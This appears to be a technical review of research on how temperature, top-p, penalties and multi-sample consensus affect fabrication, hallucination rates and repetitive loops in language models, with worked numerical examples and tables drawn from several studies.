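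Greedy decoding also removes the variation between runs that can warn a user an answer is invented. At temperature 1, two runs of the second model give the same response only about 27% of the time, but at temperature 0 every run gives the same invented height.

### A large test on questions about documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion parameters. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and developed the test, RIKER. Its software creates a database of made-up facts, then uses templates to turn them into documents. Because the database contains every fact, the software can score answers without a human or AI judge.

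Some questions ask about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, and others about details that a particular document leaves out. Roig calls the error rate on these questions the fabrication rate. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. All 35 models worked with 32,000 tokens of text, 26 also with 128,000, and 11 also with 200,000. The study used about 172 billion tokens.

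Roig then compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%), but the lowest fabrication rate in 42 (47%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero "can actively increase hallucination rates for the majority of models".

The count doesn't support that conclusion, because temperature 0 was compared with three higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect, temperature 0 would win in about 25% of the 90 combinations (22 or 23). It won in 42 (47%), far more than chance would explain. Some combinations aren't independent because they run the same model on different hardware, but even with half as many independent cases, a 47% share would be very unlikely by chance.

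Temperature 0 is not necessarily better for most models either. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the models and fell steadily in the other half, temperature 0 would produce the least fabrication in half of the comparisons and *T* = 1 in the other half. That would also fit the 47%, and the two models in the table would produce this kind of split. Comparing temperature 0 with each higher temperature separately would show whether it is better for most models, but Roig reports only whether zero or any of the other three did best. A developer has to choose one temperature in advance and can't count on the best of three.

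### The size of the effect

Many of these wins were probably small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about two percentage points. The largest gaps were 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. At 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below two points.

Roig gives no such summary for fabrication, but the published results allow an estimate. We can compare each model's fabrication rate at the settings that gave it the best overall accuracy with its lowest fabrication rate at any temperature on any hardware. At 32,000 tokens, the median difference is 0.2 points, and the largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. For 14 of the 35 models, there is no difference. A developer who has already chosen the temperature for accuracy would therefore usually gain almost nothing by adjusting it to reduce fabrication.

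Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. At temperature 0, Qwen3 235B fabricated answers 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. The table compares that gap with the effects of other changes.

| What differs | Example | Fabrication rates |
|---|---|---|
| The server, same type | Qwen3 235B, 32,000 tokens, *T* = 0 | 21.6% and 24.0% |
| Temperature, 0 or 1 | DeepSeek V3.1, 128,000 tokens | 7.7% and 9.8% |
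| Hardware and software version | DeepSeek V3.1, 32,000 tokens, *T* = 0 | 6.4% and 14.4% |
| Text length, 32,000 or 200,000 tokens | GLM 4.6, best settings | 7.0% and 69.5% |
| The model | GLM 4.5 and Granite 4.0 H Tiny, 32,000 tokens, best settings | 1.2% and 78.3% |

Roig suspects that DeepSeek's higher fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens came from an older version of vLLM rather than the hardware. No other model showed such a gap. If Roig is right, a software update can change the fabrication rate more than temperature usually does.

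The choice of model matters most. The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions at 32,000 tokens, even at its best settings. Models that are good at finding facts can still fabricate often. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% and 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but GLM fabricated answers 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%. Fabrication varied more between model families than with model size, so Roig suggests that developers have to train models specifically to resist it.

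Supplying less text can also reduce fabrication. With 200,000 tokens, every model had a fabrication rate of at least 10%, though the rate rose far less for some models than for others. Qwen3 Next 80B started at 7.0%, the same as GLM 4.6, and rose only to 10.3%.

### Loops at temperature 0

Roig's strongest evidence against temperature 0 concerns loops, which greedy decoding has no random choice to break. The study counts every answer that reached the maximum length as a loop. These are some of the models with the highest rates:

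| Model | Tokens of text | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.4 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

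The loop rate fell with each increase in temperature for these models, a much more consistent trend than any in the fabrication results. GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at *T* = 1, a ratio Roig emphasises, but the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller ratio, about 7 to 1, but a larger practical problem, because it lost one answer in seven to loops at temperature 0.

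With 32,000 tokens, most models almost never looped at any temperature. Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise between accuracy, fabrication and loops. That makes sense for long documents if the model loops in testing. For short documents, the study gives little reason to raise the temperature above 0. A higher temperature doesn't always prevent loops, since Qwen3 4B still looped in 8% of its answers at *T* = 1. Roig did not test repetition penalties, which might stop loops at temperature 0.

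All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a closed commercial model. The documents were synthetic and in English. Roig tested no temperatures between 0 and 0.4, a range many developers use for factual work, and none above 1.

### Answers from the model's own knowledge

Temperature matters just as little when models have to rely on what they learned in training. Fan and colleagues started conversations with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and a second model asked follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An AI judge then searched the web to check whether each source existed and supported the claim. For programming, it looked for invented packages and functions instead.

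Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. GLM-4.7's rate was 77.1% at 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. The differences were larger within single subjects but had no clear direction. On legal questions, for example, GLM-4.7's rate was 67.7% at 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1.

Giving Claude Opus 4.5 a web search tool had a far greater effect than temperature, halving its average fabrication rate to about 30%. In programming, however, the rate stayed the same in one of the four languages and rose in the other three.

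Pan and colleagues found that temperature had almost no effect on complete answers to questions about disputed facts. They also counted failed answers, which included none of the verified versions or clearly endorsed a false one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the failure rate by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points in three models and raised it by 0.9 points in the fourth, Gemma-4-31B. Because "I don't know" also counted as a failure, the failure rate doesn't measure fabrication alone. Across all 32 models in the study, failure rates ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% for Qwen3.5-2B.

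### Prompts compared with temperature

Suppose an instruction to abstain when unsure raises the logit of "not in the document" by one point in the second model from the Mount Everbriar example. The probability of that answer rises from 0.3 to 0.54, and the probability of the leading height falls from 0.35 to 0.23. At *T* = 1, the share of fabricated answers drops from 70% to 46%. Under greedy decoding, it drops from 100% to zero, so an instruction can make lowering the temperature reduce fabrication instead of increasing it.

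*Multi model assurance analysis* (2025) tested six models on clinical case descriptions that each contained a false detail. A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on that detail. Each model was tested with default settings, with a cautionary prompt and at temperature 0. The prompt lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Temperature 0 did not significantly reduce the rate.

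That null result is more informative than many because the study collected 5,400 responses. If it divided them equally among its three conditions, each had 1,800, so a benefit of more than three or four points would probably have shown up, and one as large as the prompt's 22-point effect could not have been missed. The design also makes it hard for a lower temperature to help, because the false detail is already in the prompt and makes the model more likely to elaborate on it. When elaboration is the most probable response, greedy decoding will produce it every time.

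In *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination*, Kabakuş (2026) tested different prompts and temperatures on three small open models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered with a plain prompt, with a few solved examples, or with an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. The prompt had a significant effect on all three models, while temperature had a comparatively minor one. Solved examples gave the highest average F1 score, 0.19.

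F1 is a poor measure of hallucination, however, because it rewards words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the false answer "Sydney is the capital of Australia" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Canberra" scores only 0.29. Solved examples may have raised the score partly by leading the models to imitate the style of the reference answers. The study's finding that prompts matter more than temperature agrees with the clinical study, but would be weak evidence on its own.

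Kabakuş also found that the "I don't know" instruction reduced precision, and suggests that it made the models too cautious. An instruction that makes models abstain more on unanswerable questions will often make them abstain more on answerable ones too, so a developer has to measure abstention on both.

*Grounded Optimization* (2026) offers weak evidence that the effect of temperature can change direction once a system has safeguards. GPT-4.1 nano rewrote personal documents, and software looked for details that the originals didn't support. Without safeguards, detected hallucinations fell from an average of 2.48 per document at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. With safeguards that included stricter prompts, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24.

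Both trends could easily be chance. Judging by the totals, each condition had only 25 documents, so the rise from 0.12 to 0.24 means six detected errors instead of three. The safeguards made a much bigger difference, but the comparison exaggerates it. According to the study, the detector could not count one type of error when the safeguards were in place, and that type made up most of the detections without them.

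### Top-p and fabrication

Lowering top-p can also either reduce or increase fabrication. At *T* = 1, the first model in the Mount Everbriar example fabricates 60% of the time with a top-p of 0.9, which removes none of its possible answers. A top-p of 0.5 leaves only the abstention and one invented height, and fabrication falls to 33%. A top-p of 0.4 leaves only the abstention, so the model never fabricates. For the second model, a top-p of 0.5 leaves the leading height and the abstention, and lowers fabrication from 70% to 54%. A top-p of 0.3 leaves only the height, so the model fabricates every time.

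Direct tests are rare. *TPC* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination in models that answer questions about images, varied top-p from 0.05 to 1. Accuracy was stable up to 0.5 and declined above that, both with ordinary sampling and with several methods for reducing hallucination.

Greedy decoding may explain why the results are stable up to a top-p of 0.5. If a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5. Any top-p up to 0.5 then keeps only that answer, so changing the setting within this range has no effect. The decline above 0.5 fits the losses from sampling that Chen and colleagues found on image questions. Neither result shows how top-p affects fabrication in answers drawn from text documents. Until someone tests that, there is little reason to expect top-p to have more effect than temperature, since neither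 can change which response ranks first.

### How much recent models differ

The latest commercial models differ widely in how often they guess, and developers can't adjust the temperature on many of them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes a test called AA-Omniscience in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods. Models answer 3,000 factual questions once each, without tools, and the firm keeps the questions private.

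The firm's hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a rate of 50%. Most of these questions have true answers, so a wrong guess is a hallucination but not always a fabrication.

The figures below come from two 2026 Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November).

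| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high reasoning effort. The 55-point gap between the top and bottom of the table is many times larger than the usual effect of temperature in the other studies.

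A model can have a lower rate and still know less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, but Carbon also guessed more often. Out of 100 questions, Carbon would get about 5 wrong and Argon about 2. The firm's overall score for both models matches the number right minus the number wrong. If the same formula applies to Claude Opus 5.5, its score of 48 implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus would then be the best of the three where a wrong answer does little harm, and Argon would be the best where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

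MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

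## Settings for long explanatory answers

A model can make fewer errors by declining to answer or by leaving facts out of a long answer. Greedy decoding tends to produce safe, general text, while sampling adds details, some of them false. This trade-off was large in older models. In more recent ones, the choice of temperature between 0 and 1 seems to matter much less, and comparing several sampled answers can remove far more errors than adjusting the settings for one.

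### Why more detail brings more errors

Suppose a model is explaining why Canberra is the capital of Australia and has just written that the city was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. It could continue with a general sentence, such as "It remains the seat of government today," or with one of many details, such as the 1908 law that chose the district or the arrival of Parliament in 1927. If the general sentence has a probability of 0.3 and ten specific ones have 0.07 each, sampling at *T* = 1 adds a detail in 70% of runs. Greedy decoding always writes the general sentence, because no single detail is as likely.

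Models generate text one token at a time rather than in whole sentences, but the effect is similar. A general phrase fits many topics, while the probability of a specific statement is split among many names, dates and numbers.

Each detail, such as a name or date, is also a new opportunity for error. A false detail can also affect what follows. When Fan and colleagues asked seven models follow-up questions about research, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later.

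An instruction can make an answer more detailed without making it more random. If the prompt asks for the main dates, the sentence about 1927 may become more likely than the general one, and greedy decoding will then choose it.

Precision and recall describe the trade-off. *VeriFact* (2025), a method for scoring long answers, defines precision as the share of an answer's facts that are correct, and recall as the share of reference facts that the answer covers. Suppose the Canberra question has ten reference facts, and each correct statement matches a different one.

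| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 4 | 9 |
| False statements | 0 | 3 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |

The long answer contains more than twice as many correct facts, but its precision is lower because only five of its eight extra statements are true. Which answer is better depends on how much harm a false statement does. If each false statement cancels out one correct statement, the long answer scores 6 and the short answer scores 4. If each cancels out two, the long answer scores 3 and the short answer still scores 4.

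A longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error, even when precision stays the same. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with four statements has an 81% chance of containing no errors, and one with twelve has a 54% chance.

### Older models and factual-nucleus sampling

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured how much sampling reduces factual accuracy in five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. These models had no instruction tuning, so they continued a text instead of answering a question. The researchers gave them true and false opening sentences and compared the continuations with Wikipedia. They calculated the share of names, dates and similar items that did not appear in the relevant article, and the share of texts that another model judged to be supported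 by Wikipedia.

When the opening was true, 20.9% of the names in the largest model's greedy text were missing from the article, compared with 33.3% at a top-p of 0.9. Wikipedia supported 31.9% of the greedy texts but only 11.8% of the sampled ones. However, 15.9% of the greedy texts were repetitive, compared with 0.1% of the sampled ones. Given a sentence about a symptom of lung cancer, for example, greedy decoding repeated one statistic about the number of diagnoses until the text reached its maximum length.

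Neither measure counts the correct facts in a text, so the study is better evidence that sampling does harm than that it adds information. Lee and colleagues also reported a diversity score, 0.90 for top-p and 0.08 for greedy decoding, but they calculated it across ten texts per prompt. Greedy decoding produces essentially the same text all ten times, so its score could hardly exceed 0.10, however informative the text was.

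Their own method, factual-nucleus sampling, rests on the idea that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early on. Their example is the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister." The first four words could still lead to a true statement, and the error comes only at the end. The method therefore lowers top-p as each sentence goes on:

$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\ p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

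Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast top-p falls, and $\omega$ is its minimum. After each full stop, top-p returns to its starting value, *p*. With *p* = 0.9, $\lambda$ = 0.9 and $\omega$ = 0.3, top-p is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth onwards.

The table shows what each part of the method adds, using the model with 1.3 billion parameters and true openings.

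| Decoding | Names not in the article | Texts supported by Wikipedia | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Falling top-p | 41.1% | 10.8% | 30.7% |
| Falling top-p with reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Falling top-p with reset and minimum of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Falling top-p with reset and minimum of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

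With a minimum of 0.3, the method's error rate was within about two percentage points of greedy decoding's, with less than a quarter of the repetition. It also made fewer errors than a lower fixed top-p at the same level of repetition. Additional training on Wikipedia reduced errors even more, from 42.1% to 23.6% with the same decoding.

Developers can use factual-nucleus sampling only if they control the decoding software, because an ordinary API request sets a single top-p for the whole answer. The method also uses a crude rule to detect new sentences, so the full stop in "Dr." would reset top-p to 0.9 just before a name, where a random choice is especially risky.

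*Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song* (2025) tests dynamic focus decoding, which aims for a better compromise between factual accuracy and varied wording. Combined with top-p, it raised a factuality score on one set of questions from 65.4 to 68.6 and made the wording slightly more varied.

### Whether a higher temperature gives better answers

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction-tuned models gained little from sampling. It compared greedy decoding with sampling at *T* = 1 on GPT-4 Turbo and six open-weight models. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 fairly simple open-ended requests whose answers are graded by an AI judge, sampling scored higher for six of the seven models, but only by 0.1 to 2.4 points. On the harder technical requests of Arena-Hard, greedy decoding scored higher for six of the seven, by up to 7.6 points.

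Song and colleagues suggest that sampling suits AlpacaEval because its requests are easier and half of them ask for information. Their results from another test, WildBench, cast doubt on the second reason. On WildBench's requests for information and advice, the category closest to explanatory question answering, greedy decoding beat sampling by 1.6, 2.3 and 8.1 points for the three models tested.

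Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose slightly with temperature. At *T* = 1.5, the model still did fairly well on open-ended requests but struggled with school mathematics and programming. At *T* = 1, it already solved only 31.8% of programming tasks, compared with 58.5% under greedy decoding. Part of the contrast may come from the scoring, because one wrong token can make a program fail its tests, while a judge may prefer a fluent explanation without noticing a wrong date.

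The more recent *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) also found large losses above *T* = 1. It tested six models on competition mathematics problems that required long reasoning. At *T* = 1.3, their accuracy was 27.4% with a top-p of 0.95, but 40.2% with a stricter rule that keeps only tokens whose logits are close to the highest. The stricter rule did about as well at *T* = 1.

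The same paper found that long source texts make high temperatures more harmful. Models had to find values hidden in novels. With a million tokens of text and *T* = 1.5, they retrieved 59% of the values with top-p and 73% to 78% with three stricter sampling rules. At *T* = 1, the choice of rule made little difference at any text length. The paper suggests that models' predictions become less certain in longer texts, so unlikely tokens are sampled more often.

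Few tests score recent models' long answers fact by fact at several temperatures. Fan and colleagues come closest, since they split most answers into single claims. Their hallucination rates hardly changed with temperature, but these rates measure only precision. If a higher temperature had doubled both the correct and the incorrect claims, the rates would have stayed the same.

Pan and colleagues provide better evidence on whether sampling adds missing facts, because they asked models for every version of a disputed fact they could recall. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hardly changed the share of complete answers. The prompt limited answers to three sentences, so temperature might have a larger effect on longer explanations.

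Summaries give even less reason to raise the temperature, because the source contains all the details they need. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, tried GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and found 0.1 worked best. They then used 0.1 for every model in the study, without testing whether a different value worked better for newer models.

### Variety between runs

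A doctor might want a model to suggest unusual diagnoses as well as obvious ones. Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy Using a Leading Large Language Model*, considered whether a low temperature could make a model overlook rare conditions. They gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, and asked for exactly three diagnoses with the most likely first. They then repeated the test without the physical examination results, for a total of 10,000 replies.

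With the examination results, the first diagnosis was correct every time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. The average number of different diagnoses per case, counted over all 250 runs, rose from 4.5 to 26.25. Despite this variety, the correct diagnosis became less likely to appear anywhere in the list of three.

The extra variety appeared across many runs, so it would not help a doctor who reads one reply. Each reply contains three diagnoses at any temperature, and at *T* = 1 it is more likely to omit the right one. Variety also had little chance to help in this test, because the model already put the right diagnosis first in all four cases at temperature 0. To find out whether sampling reveals rare conditions, researchers would need cases that the model misses at temperature 0.

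Four cases are also too few to predict how much accuracy would fall in other cases. At *T* = 1, accuracy fell to 70.4% for ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, but stayed at 100% for carbon monoxide poisoning.

In some models, temperature adds little variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested 20 combinations of temperature (0.2 to 1) and top-p (0.85 to 1) on three versions of a small model, OLMo 3 7B. All three had been through some post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each story, an automated judge decided which of two other stories had a more similar narrative.

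Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature clearly affected only the version trained on example answers but not yet on preferences between answers. When one of the two candidates came from this version, the judge picked it 99.2% of the time at *T* = 0.2 and 76.9% at *T* = 1. The two versions with further training hardly changed. Thennal D K and Hatzel link this to earlier findings that post-training distorts a model's probabilities, which makes temperature less effective.

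If post-training affects explanations the way it affects stories, raising the temperature to 1 may not make an assistant's answer much more informative. But the story results don't establish whether it would make the answer less accurate. The judge would consider two stories with the same plot similar even if their names and dates differed, whereas changing a single date in an explanation can introduce an error. Stories also have no factual answer key, so they can't be used to check whether an added detail is true.

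### Combining several sampled answers

A developer can also sample several answers, keep the claims on which they agree and write one answer from those. This extends majority voting to long text, where two answers are almost never identical. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, do it in four steps:

1. The model writes five answers at a temperature of 0.9.
2. Software lines up the answers word by word and finds the passages that all five share.
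3. A second model compares the passages in between and groups those with the same meaning.
4. The software joins the text that appears in enough of the answers. The second model then corrects the grammar, or abstains if the remaining text is too fragmented.

The method relies on true details recurring more often than invented ones. Suppose that each answer independently includes a particular true detail 60% of the time, a particular invented one 10% of the time, and a false belief that the model holds firmly 90% of the time. These are the chances that each ends up in the final answer:

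| Detail | Single answer | In at least 2 of 5 answers | In at least 3 of 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detail | 60% | 91% | 68% |
| Occasional invention | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| Repeated error | 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With either threshold, the combined answer is more likely than a single one to include the true detail and less likely to include the occasional invention. But it is also more likely to include the repeated error. A higher threshold removes more inventions but also more true details.

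Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a model should decline, such as questions with a false premise and requests for scientific references to support an incorrect claim. The table gives hallucination rates for greedy decoding, the average sampled answer, a consensus that a second model wrote directly from the five answers, and the full method with a threshold of three out of five.

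| Model | Questions | Greedy | Average sample | Direct consensus | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | False premises | 16% | 17% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | False premises | 49% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | References | 67% | 66% | 29% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | References | 30% | 26% | 26% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | References | 41% | 54% | 7% | 2% |

Greedy decoding and sampling at 0.9 differed by at most four points in four of the five rows, while the full method cut the rate by more than half in all of them. Simply asking a second model for the consensus was unreliable and worsened results on false premises.

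The researchers' test on short biographies is an important check because always abstaining would have given a perfect score on those questions. For 25 people, the method produced an average of 19.0 correct and 8.6 false statements per biography. An earlier method, which uses a model to split the answers into separate claims, produced 27.3 correct and 20.8 false statements. Only about 40% of the earlier method's extra statements were correct, so the choice between the two again depends on how much harm a false statement does.

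The main drawback is the extra computation. The system has to generate five answers instead of one, and the second model used an average of 13,392 further tokens per biography, compared with 76,220 for the earlier method. Users also have to wait for all five answers before they see the first word of the final one.

The samples must also differ from one another, which rules out greedy decoding. But the method doesn't require a specific temperature value, so it should work with commercial models that sample at a fixed temperature.

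Combining passages works less well when each step of an explanation depends on the previous one, because removing a step can break the argument. For mathematics, Ghosh and colleagues instead find the points where the answers diverge and ask the model to check its reasoning there. With Llama-3.3-70B, this method solved 65% of the problems in one set, while majority voting solved 59%.

### Errors that every answer repeats

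Comparing samples can't reveal an error that all of them contain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that drew 15 answers per question and measured how much their meanings varied. The score was the chance that this method would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The method scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 when all 15 answers made the same mistake. These repeated errors were no rarer in larger models. The 2026 paper adds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so the problem may be worse in reasoning models.

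*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found many such errors in GPT-4.1's answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions. Several people ran the same questions separately, and in 28% of cases each got a unanimous wrong answer. Some of this agreement came from the options' positions. When the researchers reordered the options, the model's majority choice kept the same content in only 56% of cases. Long answers have no option letters, but this result suggests that asking a question in different ways can reveal some errors that repeated sampling misses.

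Comparing answers from different models can catch mistakes that only one of them makes, but models also leave out some of the same information. Pan and colleagues asked 32 models how many votes in favour were reported at the first reading of New Zealand's bill on same-sex marriage. Some published sources give 78 and others give 80, but no model gave both figures. Combining the models' answers claim by claim would at best have kept one figure and would not have shown that sources disagree. To catch such omissions and repeated errors, a system has to check the answer against documents.

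## Stopping repetition without damaging the answer

A model caught in a loop repeats the same text until it reaches the length limit. The user waits, pays for thousands of useless tokens and may get no answer at all. A higher temperature, a penalty or a rule that stops the run can each prevent or end some loops. But penalties also make the model less likely to produce the names, digits and punctuation that a correct answer has to repeat.

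### How a loop forms

A model that has just finished a sentence might give a probability of 0.4 to repeating it and split the other 0.6 among many different continuations. Greedy decoding repeats the sentence, and because each copy makes another more likely, it never stops. Sampling at *T* = 1 would probably have moved on at the start, but once the probability of another copy reaches 99%, sampling will also write about 100 more on average.

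In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) reproduced this build-up in a small model they trained to find paths through a graph. When one in 1,000 training examples was a loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it had started looping, the probability of another loop rose towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A language model could learn the same behaviour from the few web pages that repeat a passage many times.

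The same experiments suggest why a loop starts. At a junction with five exits, the training examples took the right exit 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. The model could not learn which exit was right, so it spread the 70% across all five and gave each about 14%. Returning to the start was easy to learn and kept its 30%. Greedy decoding therefore went back again and again, and reached the goal in only 5.5% of runs, when picking an exit at random would have succeeded in 20%. In general, if the easy step has a probability of *p* in training and the model can't tell the right step from *n* − 1 others, greedy decoding goes back whenever

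$$p>\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With *p* = 0.3, three exits are enough. In a reasoning model, the easy step might be restating a known fact, and the hard one might be finding the next step of a proof.

Pipis and colleagues also ran open-weight reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while the larger model it learned from looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

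Several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped in the same study. Loops are therefore mainly a problem for reasoning models, for small models, and in long documents, where Roig also found them.

### Raising the temperature

Greedy decoding is a poor default for small models like the two tested in *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), even when the final answer is a single number. On mathematics problems, the distilled DeepSeek model scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 12.7% and 31.5%. The paper attributes the gap to repetitive loops and to responses that hit the length limit.

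Model makers give matching advice. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, recommends 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons, and warns in capital letters against greedy decoding. The recommended temperatures for newer models are higher. Qwen suggests 1.0 for general tasks with Qwen3.6 in thinking mode. Together AI, a company that hosts models, reports that DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for V4 Pro. It adds that developers should control length with a token limit rather than a lower temperature, which can degrade the reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives the usual temperature range as 0.6 to 1.

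A higher temperature lets the model leave a loop, but the model still lacks the step it failed to learn. In a version of the graph task whose training examples sometimes included attempts at wrong exits, the model at *T* = 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal within the limit only 72% of the time. On the AIME problems, OpenThinker3 still wrote much longer responses than its teacher at high temperatures. Raising the temperature almost solved the problem when the model's errors were small. In another version of the task, where the model only slightly preferred the same exits on every visit, greedy decoding succeeded 44% of the time and sampling about 99%.

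### What the penalties do to a loop

Only some of the penalties have a stronger effect as a loop goes on. Suppose the next repeated token in a loop has a logit of 20 and a probability of 99%. The only alternative is a token that the text has not yet used, which therefore has a logit of about 15.4.

| Remedy | What it changes | Chance of leaving the loop when sampling | Whether greedy decoding leaves |
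|---|---|---|---|
| None (*T* = 1) | Nothing | 1% | No |
| *T* = 1.5 | Narrows the gap between all tokens | 4.5% | Not applicable |
| Presence penalty of 1.5 | Subtracts 1.5 once | 4.3% | No |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | Divides the logit by 1.2 once | 22% | No |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, after 20 uses | Subtracts 0.5 per use | 99.6% | Yes, after 10 uses |

Only the frequency penalty is certain to break the loop eventually. In OpenAI's API, a presence penalty can subtract at most 2, which is less than the gap of 4.6. It does even less in a long text, where most common tokens have already appeared. It then lowers the looping token and the alternative equally, which doesn't change the choice between them.

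The frequency penalty grows each time a token is repeated, which breaks loops but also makes the penalty unusable for long reasoning. If commas make up 3% of a 10,000-token chain of thought, a penalty of 0.3 ends up subtracting 90 from the comma's logit, which effectively bans it. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 at temperature 0, the model repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then picked another token and repeated that.

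Ginart and colleagues tested a range of penalties on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, using AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values. The repetition penalty worked better, but up to about 4% of responses still looped at low temperatures. When the repetition penalty was raised further, the model could no longer use spaces and full stops properly.

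The paper's own method, the LZ penalty, borrows from file compression. Compression programs save space by replacing a passage with a pointer to an earlier copy, so text that compresses well is repetitive. At each step, the software calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text, multiplies that number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's logit. A token that has not appeared in the last 512 tokens adds about 17 bits, which raises its logit by about 2.5 points, while a token that continues a long repeated passage loses up to 0.15. The adjustments therefore span less than three points however long the text becomes, and old repetitions no longer count.

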